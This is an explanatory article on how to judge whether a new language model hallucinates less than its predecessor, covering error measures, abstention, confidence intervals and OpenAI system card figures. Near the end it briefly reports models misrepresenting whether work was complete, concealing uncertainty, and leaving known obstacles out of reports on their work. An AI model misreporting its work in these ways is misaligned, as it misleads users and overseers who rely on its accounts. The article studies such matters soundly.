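# Does a new model hallucinate less than its predecessor when release benchmarks show no detectable difference?

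## How is a new model's hallucination rate compared with the old one's at release?

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, and it can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

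When a developer releases a new model (the successor), it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's safety and capability tests. Many cards compare the successor's hallucination rate with that of the model it replaces (the predecessor). When the two rates are close, readers need to know what the developer counted, and how precisely, before drawing conclusions from the difference.

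### From prompts to a published rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (5 May 2026) contains a comparison that is easy to follow. GPT-5.5 Instant was used in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, until 6 August 2026, when newer models replaced it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

The developer first identifies the predecessor. Here that was GPT-5.3 Instant, since no model is named GPT-5.4 Instant. The choice takes more thought when a company offers several models at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a table of six pairs of old and new models, including o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini.

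OpenAI used three sets of prompts for GPT-5.5 Instant: prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI deliberately made all three sets hard, because it is difficult to detect a difference between two models on prompts where both rarely err.

Both models then answer the prompts. The predecessor's figures come from its latest version, so they may differ slightly from those OpenAI published at its release.

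A language model, called a model grader, usually judges whether another model's long answers are correct. The grader for GPT-5.5 Instant had access to the web and looked for factual errors in each response. The GPT-5 card describes one such procedure in more detail, for prompts from public tests of long answers. OpenAI's o3 model first listed all the factual claims in each response that were relevant to the prompt. OpenAI then passed each group of ten claims to another instance of o3, which searched the web and marked every claim true, false or unsure.

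The last step is to calculate error rates from the marks. For each prompt set, OpenAI published the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one such error. It reported significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets.

### Four measures of hallucination

Hallucination is simplest to measure on short questions with one right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 such questions, including one about who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A model grades each reply against a reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, as when a reply names the right footballer and then tentatively adds a wrong one. A reply that gives no specific answer, such as "I don't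 know", counts as not attempted.

In the common measures below, N is the number of questions, C is the number of correct answers and I is the number of incorrect answers.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| False answers over all questions | I / N |
| False answers over attempted questions | I / (C + I) |
| Claim-level rate | false claims / all claims checked |
| Response-level rate | responses with at least one false claim / all responses |

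The measures in the top two rows can rank the same models in opposite orders. In results that Wei and colleagues published in November 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave false answers to 19.6% of all questions, compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Haiku abstained on three quarters of the questions, and about 79% of the answers it did give were wrong, compared with about 62% for GPT-4o. Haiku might suit a user who wants as few wrong answers as possible, but GPT-4o is the better choice for one who wants the answers they do get to be right more often.

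Long answers need the other two measures because one answer can mix true and false claims. A biography, for example, may contain thirty claims, two of them false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 responses of 10 claims each and that 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 5%. If the false claims fall in 50 different responses, the response-level rate is 50%. If they are all in five responses, so that every claim in those five is false, the response-level rate is 5%.

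The response-level rate also depends on length. If every claim had an independent 2% chance of being false (another invented figure), about 18% of 10-claim responses and 33% of 20-claim responses would contain at least one error. A successor that wrote longer answers would therefore look worse by this measure even if its claim-level rate were unchanged.

Developers can compute the claim-level rate by pooling the claims from all responses, or by finding the share of false claims in each response and averaging those shares. Suppose one response has 2 claims, 1 of them false, and another has 18 claims, all true. Pooling gives a rate of 5% (1 in 20), while averaging gives 25% (the mean of 50% and 0%). *FActScore* (2023), a test that asks models for biographies, uses the average and includes only prompts the model responds to. The *FActScore* paper also warns that a model can raise its score by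 abstaining more or stating fewer facts.

System cards can also differ in how severe an error must be to count. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI counted minor and major errors at the level of claims, but only major errors at the level of responses. The GPT-5.5 Instant card counts responses with "at least one factual error" and does not distinguish minor errors from major ones. The response-level rates in the two cards are therefore not directly comparable.

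### Abstention, and why accuracy is a different quantity

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, C / N. On a test that permits abstention, the remaining questions include both false answers and abstentions, so two models with the same accuracy can have very different shares of false answers.

OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini are the clearest example. The GPT-5 card of 7 August 2025 gives the models' accuracy and error rates on SimpleQA without web access. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post of 5 September 2025 accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, adds the abstention rates. The bottom row is calculated from the rows above it.

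| SimpleQA, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini (successor) | o4-mini (predecessor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| False answers over all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention | 52% | 1% |
| False answers over attempted questions | 54% | 76% |

The two models are nearly equal in accuracy, with the older one giving about 90 more correct answers on 4,326 questions. But the older model also gave roughly 2,100 more false answers, almost three times as many as its successor. When only attempted questions are counted, its rate of false answers is 1.4 times the successor's. The gap is smaller on this measure because most of the successor's gain comes from declining to answer, though it is also somewhat more reliable when it does answer. A claim that two models show "no difference", or that hallucinations fell by two thirds, is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

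Kalai and colleagues argue that a pattern like o4-mini's follows from the way most tests award points. Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model that has a chance p of guessing right earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero, even at the 1-in-365 odds of guessing a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare a hypothetical Model A, which signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, with a Model B that is similar except that it guesses wherever A would abstain. Model B gets the higher accuracy score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the other, WildBench, can give partial credit. They conclude that such scores favour models that guess, since developers choose between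 candidate models partly on these scores.

A rise in accuracy in a system card can come from more knowledge or from more guessing, and a fall can come from less guessing. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this by having four models answer every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed. If they did, the researchers kept the first answer, and if not, they counted an abstention. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while false answers fell from about 28% to about 9% (the false-answer rates are derived from the scores in the paper). The underlying model was the same, but it would look worse if compared on accuracy alone.

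The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t / (1 − t) points, while a correct one earns 1 point. With a probability p of being correct, the average gain from answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

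With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 points per hundred questions on the 2025 figures and o4-mini scores −51, compared with 22 and 24 under accuracy scoring. The older model leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one. This comparison is a little unfair to o4-mini, since neither model was told about a penalty. But when Kalai and colleagues also ran both models with the scoring rule in the prompt, the newer one, which they call GPT-5-mini, was more accurate. Its two-point deficit on the standard test probably reflects caution more than missing knowledge.

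The rate of false answers is still not a sufficient measure by itself. A model that always abstains scores 0% but is useless. Dividing false answers by attempted questions has a similar problem, because a model could attempt a single easy question, get it right and also score 0%. Users rarely state a penalty for false answers when they ask something, as the paper concedes, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. If a model card reports accuracy, false answers and abstentions together, readers can apply whatever penalty suits them.

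### The sampling error in a single rate

A test contains a few hundred or a few thousand questions out of the endless number that its makers could have written. Another selection would have given a somewhat different rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of similar ones, and the model's rate on that population as the quantity of interest. The standard error measures how far the observed rate typically strays from it by chance. For a rate p on n independent questions it is

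√( p × (1 − p) / n ).

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it.

Suppose a model gives 80 false answers to 400 questions. Its rate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from 16.1% to 23.9%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many questions, or 1,600. On SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions, the successor's 26% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so sampling error can't explain a gap of 49 points. A gap of two points is less clear, and judging it requires a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates.

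The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If one drew many sets of questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Reading this one interval as a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 16.1% and 23.9% is a common mistake, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

On small tests, the simple formula's 95% intervals contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with a known true rate, the intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The problem is clearest when the measured error rate is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a model makes no errors on 50 questions. The formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that the model never makes errors. The Wilson interval, an older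 formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 7%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for tests that score each item right or wrong. Hallucination tests in medicine or law, where errors can have the gravest consequences, may well be small because their prompts are expensive to write and check.

The formula assumes independent observations, but a claim-level rate counts many claims from the same response, and these are hardly independent. A model that confuses two people of the same name will get many claims in a biography wrong together. Miller gives a correction for questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. The same reasoning applies to claims within a response. If a card's rate is based on 10,000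 claims from 500 responses, its precision may be closer to that of 500 observations than of 10,000.

### Scores, models and users

Behind the phrase "hallucinates less" lie three questions, and the same pair of numbers can answer them differently.

One question is whether the successor did better on exactly these prompts. The answer doesn't depend on how well the prompts represent anything else. Chance still affects the scores, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, but running each question several times reduces this effect.

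The models can also be compared on all questions of this kind, including those not in the test. The selection of test questions then adds uncertainty that repeated runs cannot remove. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a third of the variance in a single-run score comes from the selection of questions and two thirds from randomness in the answers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the test questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

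The standard error formula assumes a population of "questions of this kind", which also needs to be described. SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports topical biases, redundant questions and incorrect reference answers in the set, and introduces a cleaner version of 1,000 prompts. SimpleQA therefore samples from something like "short questions that a GPT-4 model got wrong, with some topics over-represented", which is a narrower population than "factual questions".

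Most people want to know whether users will see fewer false statements. To measure that, the test prompts would have to resemble what users ask, and the model would have to run under the settings they use. OpenAI states that its figures for GPT-5.5 Instant "do not reflect production prevalence", meaning how often errors occur in actual ChatGPT use. Settings also differ among users of the same model. In August 2025, OpenAI noted that ChatGPT could browse the web by default, while many requests from software developers ran without browsing.

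Accuracy can also depend on whether a question is asked alone or as part of a longer request. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that give better short answers also give better long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) examined this by asking 16 models the same factual questions both ways. Across 600 queries, the short and long answers disagreed systematically. For example, a model could give Einstein's year of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. We therefore cannot assume that a new model's gains on short questions carry over to long answers, though the study does not show that they disappear.

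A new model can have a lower hallucination rate per claim than its predecessor and still give users more false claims per response, if its responses contain more claims. In a hypothetical example, the old model makes 10 claims per response and 3% are false, while the new model makes 20 and 2% are false. The new model's rate is a third lower, but its responses contain an average of 0.4 false claims, up from 0.3.

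## What have developers reported about hallucination from one model to the next?

New models don't always hallucinate less than the ones they replace. The best-known increase appeared in OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 16% for the predecessor, o1, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. Sampling chance is unlikely to explain the gap between o1 and o3. Even on a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a 17-point difference would be nearly three times its standard error.

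But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. If these figures are shares of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% of them and o3 on only 8%. Answering more questions would then explain only part of the rise in wrong answers, because about 25% of o1's attempted answers would be wrong, compared with 36% of o3's.

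Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-5 card reported large reductions in hallucination. On prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, the share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of responses containing a major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main, the reductions relative to its predecessor, GPT-4o, were 26% and 44%. The response-level reductions are larger, but they cover only major errors.

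### OpenAI's claims from April to September 2026

The table below covers five OpenAI documents: the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and an August update of GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, of which Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest.

| Date | Successor and predecessor | Prompts | Reported change |
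| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | Claims "23% more likely to be factually correct"; responses contain an error 3% less often |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | Three sets | "significant improvements" on each set |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | "slightly fewer factual errors" |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Luna (August), GPT-5.5 Instant | Three sets | Error rates over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts, roughly 30% lower on the others |
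| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol (August), GPT-5.5 Instant | Three sets | Error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | "substantially fewer factual errors" |

The three sets are OpenAI's fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts. The user-flagged prompts come from older models' failures, and that selection alone can make a newer model look better.

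All six comparisons report an improvement, but the text of these hallucination sections gives no error rates, prompt counts or confidence intervals. The rates, and any indication of their precision, are in the charts. From the text alone, a 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. OpenAI does print intervals for some other tests, such as the 95% confidence intervals in the Astra card's table of results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

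AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. Without knowing how many claims and responses OpenAI counted, a reader can't check whether the figure is as precise as its decimal suggests.

Readers can't work out how much less Astra hallucinates than GPT-5.4 by chaining the table's rows together, because OpenAI changed what it measured between April and July, and the old models' figures come from their latest versions. OpenAI also warns in the GPT-5.6 card that scores for disallowed content from different cards are generally not comparable, because graders, datasets and policies change. Graders and datasets can change for hallucination tests too.

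### How GPT-5.5 could gain 23% on claims and 3% on responses

According to the GPT-5.5 card, the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5's tendency to make more claims per response.

To see how this works, let q be the claim-level rate and m the number of claims in a response. If errors are independent, all m claims are true with probability (1 − q)^m. The response-level rate is therefore

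1 − (1 − q)^m.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes 10 claims per response and 5% of them are false. Then 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%, of its responses contain an error. The new model's claim-level error rate is 23% lower, at 3.85%. If it also made 10 claims per response, 32.5% of its responses would contain an error, nearly a fifth fewer. But if it made 12.5 claims, the extra claims would offset most of that improvement, and 38.8% of its responses would contain an error, only about 3% fewer than the old model's.

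In this example, the average response has 12 true claims instead of 9.5, and about 0.48 false ones instead of 0.5. A reader who wants a full account of a subject gets more information for about the same risk of being misled, but someone who needs every sentence to be right, say to paste the answer into a report, is hardly better off.

On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of answers to clinicians' questions, GPT-5.5's responses were about 15% longer than GPT-5.4's. On the original HealthBench, which covers health questions more broadly, they were about the same length. These figures give OpenAI's explanation only modest support, because the prompts differ from the user-flagged ones and character counts don't measure the number of claims.

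A successor could also produce such a pair of numbers without writing longer responses, by removing some of the false claims in a response but not all of them. For example, suppose both models write 1,000 responses of 10 claims each. If the predecessor makes 1,000 false claims spread over 400 responses and the successor makes 770 spread over 388, the successor's claim-level rate is 23% lower and its response-level rate is 3% lower. Publishing the average number of claims per response for both models would show how much each explanation contributes.

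The phrase "23% more likely to be factually correct" is ambiguous. Read literally, it means the share of correct claims was multiplied by 1.23, rising from 80% to 98.4%, for example. It could also mean that the share of false claims fell by 23%, as in the example above. The second reading seems more likely, because the literal one would put the new share of correct claims above 100% unless at least about 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were false. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they provoke errors, so the literal reading is still possible.

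### GPT-5.6 Sol and "slightly fewer factual errors"

The July comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 came closest of the six to showing no difference. OpenAI again used user-flagged conversations, but instead of the claim-level rate, it reported how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the specific error the user had flagged. Sol made "slightly fewer factual errors" and repeated the flagged ones "significantly less often".

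"Slightly" might describe a small but well-measured improvement, or one smaller than its sampling error. Readers can't tell which without knowing the number of conversations. OpenAI names no statistical test for either result, so even "significantly" may just mean "considerably". OpenAI also says the card shows performance at different levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering). If the hallucination chart does too, "slightly" summarizes several comparisons, and Sol may have done better at some levels than at others.

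A model can stop making a known error and still make others, so the results on the two measures are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes an error in 60 of 100 conversations and repeats the flagged error in 30 of them. The new model makes an error in 57 and repeats the flagged one in 12. The number of conversations with only other errors has risen from 30 to 45. In some of these, the old model may have made both kinds of error and the new model dropped only the flagged one. If the flagged error was rare from the start, say falling from 5 conversations to 2, the number with only other errors stays at 55. The repeat rate is the better measure of whether OpenAI fixed problems that users had reported, while the rate of any error is closer to what users would notice.

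Length complicates this comparison too, but in the opposite direction from the GPT-5.5 comparison. Sol's responses were about 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's on HealthBench and about 15% shorter on HealthBench Professional. In the invented example with a 5% claim-level rate, cutting a response from 10 claims to 8.5 lowers the response-level rate from 40.1% to 35.3%. If Sol's answers to the flagged conversations were shorter by a similar amount, it could have made "slightly fewer" errors by this measure even if its claims were no more reliable. The claim-level rate would have helped to settle this, but the July text doesn't include it.

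### Fabricated facts in ordinary conversations

The same cards contain results from more typical conversations. To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and labels the new answers automatically. OpenAI uses one of the labels, "fabricated facts", to look for deception, so it does not directly measure hallucination.

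OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 card that this category became more common than with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It suspects that many cases are false alarms caused by its de-identification process, which removes personal details from conversations. The process might also have affected the two models differently. OpenAI says it will investigate further.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a two-sided Fisher exact test, which checks whether two rates differ by more than chance would explain, with a threshold of 0.1 and no correction for the number of categories. The changes it found significant were a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty and a fall of about 30% in misrepresenting whether work was complete, but not a fall in fabricated facts. OpenAI mentions fabricated facts when discussing increases, which it considers not particularly high-risk because the category is very rare and its automated judge is imprecise.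 In July 2026, then, OpenAI reported slightly fewer factual errors on hard prompts and no significant fall in fabricated facts on typical ones. These results are compatible because changes are hard to detect when events are rare and the judge is unreliable.

OpenAI also checked the simulation by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own past conversations. The simulated rates of misaligned behaviour differed from the actual rates by a median factor of 1.5. A 10% change looks small by comparison, but OpenAI compares one simulation with another, so errors that affect both models equally should cancel out.

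### The August update and the words "statistically significant"

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of Sol and Luna. It described both as "substantial improvements" in factuality, but used the words "statistically significant" only for Sol.

Luna's improvement may still have been significant. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that, on high-stakes prompts, answers with at least one error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. These reductions are similar, so if Sol's was significant, Luna's probably was too.

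The models may differ on the other two prompt sets, where Luna's error rates fell by only about 30%. Suppose that the predecessor made errors in 40% of its responses to 100 prompts (both numbers are invented). A cut of 60%, to 16%, would be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, but a cut of 30%, to 28%, would not be if we treat the two sets of responses as independent samples. With 200 prompts, both cuts would be significant. The wording may therefore depend as much on the number of prompts as on the quality of the model.

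The July and August claims both refer to "GPT-5.6 Sol" but concern different versions of it. In July, Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. In August, a version tuned for chat had error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, on a wider range of prompts. Because the predecessor and the prompts also differed, the August figures don't show that Sol itself improved by 60% in a month.

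### Reasoning effort in the Astra and Terra results

In the Astra card, OpenAI again used the user-flagged conversations and the two measures from July. GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged errors. The gains were "particularly pronounced" at settings where the model answers quickly with little reasoning.

Figures for a later model show how much such settings matter. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives error rates for Terra and GPT-5.6 Terra on an OpenAI test of prompts that tend to induce errors. The article doesn't define an error or give the number of prompts. The 22.3% figure is calculated from the reported 18-point fall.

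| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra | Fall in points | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% | 36.9 | 69% |
| Maximum | 22.3% | 4.3% | 18.0 | 81% |

The gain is larger at low effort in percentage points, but larger at maximum effort in relative terms. "Particularly pronounced at low settings" could therefore be true only in percentage points, and OpenAI doesn't specify in its text on Astra which calculation it used.

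The old model's error rate at low effort is also more than twice its rate at maximum effort, so comparing the two models at different effort settings can be misleading. The new model's error rate at low effort is 25% lower than the old model's at maximum effort, and its rate at maximum effort is 92% lower than the old model's at low effort. In the August card, OpenAI writes that it ran "all safety evaluations" at the models' lowest deployed reasoning settings because that is how most people use them. It gives disallowed content and mental health as examples but doesn't mention hallucination.

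### GPT-6 Luna, an update with more errors

The clearest recent increase in hallucination came from an update to an existing model. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans on 7 October 2026, and on 29 October it released a version with shorter, less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in a system card addendum that the new version had higher factual error rates on all six measures. These are probably the claim-level and response-level rates on the three prompt sets, as in August.

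OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart and doesn't state the size of the increase in the text. The addendum has tables for other tests. Luna's length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 on HealthBench and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder version, HealthBench Hard. OpenAI also gives a standard error for a mental health test.

Average response length fell about 12%, from 3,361 characters to 2,970. Shorter responses should contain fewer errors, so if Luna's answers to the hallucination prompts shrank by a similar amount, the higher response-level rates understate how much less reliable its claims became. If a 12% cut in length means 12% fewer claims, a model that used to make 10 claims per response now makes 8.8. In the invented example, its claim-level rate would have to rise from 5% to about 5.7% to keep the response-level rate at 40.1%.

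The choice of predecessor changes the conclusion. The 29 October version still had lower error rates than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, so OpenAI could truthfully have announced that the new Luna hallucinates less than that model. But someone who had used Luna since 7 October would have seen it get worse. Users learn more from a comparison with the version they had the day before, and OpenAI, to its credit, published both comparisons. An earlier addendum from OpenAI (2025) also compared versions of a single model, the August version of GPT-5 Instant and its October update, in connection with changes to how the model responds to people in distress.

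### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic treats hallucination as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of the system card for the company's Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for factual hallucinations and for input hallucinations, which concern the material a model is given. Other tests check whether the model accepts a false premise or gives in when a user pushes back. Anthropic also includes calibration in honesty, meaning that a model should express suitable uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low.

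The digest concludes overall that Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. This ranking doesn't show how large the differences were. Some model has to come first on each measure, even if its lead is far smaller than the sampling error. Coming first on nearly all of them is stronger evidence of a real difference, though the measures may overlap in what they test.

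T3's *Google's new AI model cuts hallucinations and promises faster responses* reports that Google has also promised lower hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which replaces Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the article gives no figures. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi concludes from Google's documents that the larger Argon model hallucinates less.

That review also accuses Google of switching between two older models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon wins every comparison. Its clearest example involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users, rather than hallucination, but the practice would distort comparisons on any measure. If a hypothetical new model had an error rate of 10% and two older ones had rates of 9% and 14%, the developer could report an improvement by leaving out the model with the 9% rate. Naming one predecessor before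 the tests and using it throughout would prevent this.

### How OpenAI words a result of no difference

OpenAI describes none of its hallucination results above as "no detectable difference". It does use similar wording for other tests, and its definitions suggest what that wording would mean in a hallucination section.

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI uses "comparable" to mean not statistically significantly different when it reports tests of whether a model avoids producing disallowed content. OpenAI checked significance with an exact paired McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which one model failed and the other did not. Two of the results show that a "comparable" rating is weak evidence that two models perform alike.

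| Share of acceptable responses | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | No |
| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | Yes |

On the hate prompts, the share of unacceptable responses nearly doubled, from 9.6% to 17.3%. OpenAI still counts the models as comparable, which here means that the test didn't establish a difference. A smaller change on sexual content was statistically significant. The likely reason is that the hate set has fewer prompts, or that more of its prompts switched between acceptable and unacceptable responses in both directions, but the table gives no counts.

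An overall result of "similar" can also hide a change in a specific behavior. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the card for OpenAI's later models, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An omission is not a hallucination, but it can mislead a user just as badly.

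The GPT-5.5 Instant card also has a test of whether a model's answers show harmful stereotypes depending on the user's name. OpenAI reports no statistically meaningful difference between the models on this test, on the grounds that "their confidence intervals overlap".

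## Do overlapping confidence intervals mean that two models hallucinate equally?

Overlapping confidence intervals don't mean that two models hallucinate equally, because their 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between their hallucination rates is statistically significant. The overlap in OpenAI's stereotype test therefore doesn't establish its conclusion that the test detected no meaningful difference, though that conclusion may be right. Anyone who applies the same reasoning to two hallucination rates will miss some real differences.

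### The interval for a difference

Each model's interval describes the uncertainty in that model's own rate. To compare the models, we need the uncertainty in the difference between the rates. If the models answer two separate, independently drawn sets of questions, their squared standard errors add up. Writing SE_A and SE_B for the standard errors of the two rates, the standard error of the difference is

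√( SE_A² + SE_B² ).

As with a single rate, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if this interval excludes zero, which happens when the gap between the two rates is larger than 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The two intervals don't overlap only if the gap between the rates is larger than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). This is always stricter than the test for a significant difference, which requires a gap larger than 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The stricter requirement allows for one rate being 1.96 standard errors too high while the other is 1.96 too low, and two independent errors of that size rarely coincide. If both rates have the same standard error, a gap of 2.77 standard errors is enough for significance, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92.

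Suppose the predecessor hallucinates on 200 of 1,000 questions and the successor on 160 of a different 1,000. Their confidence intervals, 17.5% to 22.5% and 13.7% to 18.3%, overlap. But the difference of 4.0 points is statistically significant, because its interval, 0.6 to 7.4 points, excludes zero. With 1,000 questions per model, any drop of about 3.4 to 4.7 points from 20% would be significant even though the two models' intervals overlap.

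Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared checking whether two confidence intervals overlap with using the standard significance test for independent estimates. When the intervals don't overlap, the standard test also finds a difference, but it sometimes finds one when they do overlap. Checking for overlap therefore misses true differences more often. Schenker and Gentleman advise against using it for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better test.

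Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is a stricter test than the standard test for a difference. Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010), in *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, calculated that when two models have the same true rate and equal standard errors, the intervals fail to overlap about 0.56% of the time, whereas the standard test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. By their formula, a true difference that the standard test would detect 80% of the time would produce separate intervals about 51% of the time. To match the standard test, the overlap check would have to use 83.4% intervals. The check is less strict when one interval is much wider than the other, as when a developer tests the successor on far more questions than the predecessor.

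*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, gives two shortcuts for independent samples. If the two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. If one interval contains the other model's observed rate, the difference is not significant. When the intervals overlap but neither contains the other model's rate, a reader has to calculate the confidence interval for the difference between the rates.

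If a system card shows both intervals, a reader can usually do that calculation for independent samples, which is a better test than checking whether the intervals overlap. Dividing the width of a standard 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error. For example, an interval from 17.5% to 22.5% is 5 points wide, so the standard error is about 1.28 points, close to the 1.26 calculated from the unrounded figures.

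### Comparing the models question by question

Developers usually give both models the same questions, so the two sets of answers aren't independent. Some questions are hard for almost any model, and a test set that happens to contain many of them raises both models' hallucination rates. This shared error cancels when you subtract one rate from the other. The formula for independent samples doesn't account for this, so it usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

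A paired comparison accounts for the cancellation. In another invented example, both models answer the same 1,000 questions. The predecessor hallucinates on 200 (20%) and the successor on 170 (17%).

| | Successor hallucinates | Successor does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predecessor hallucinates | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Predecessor does not | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

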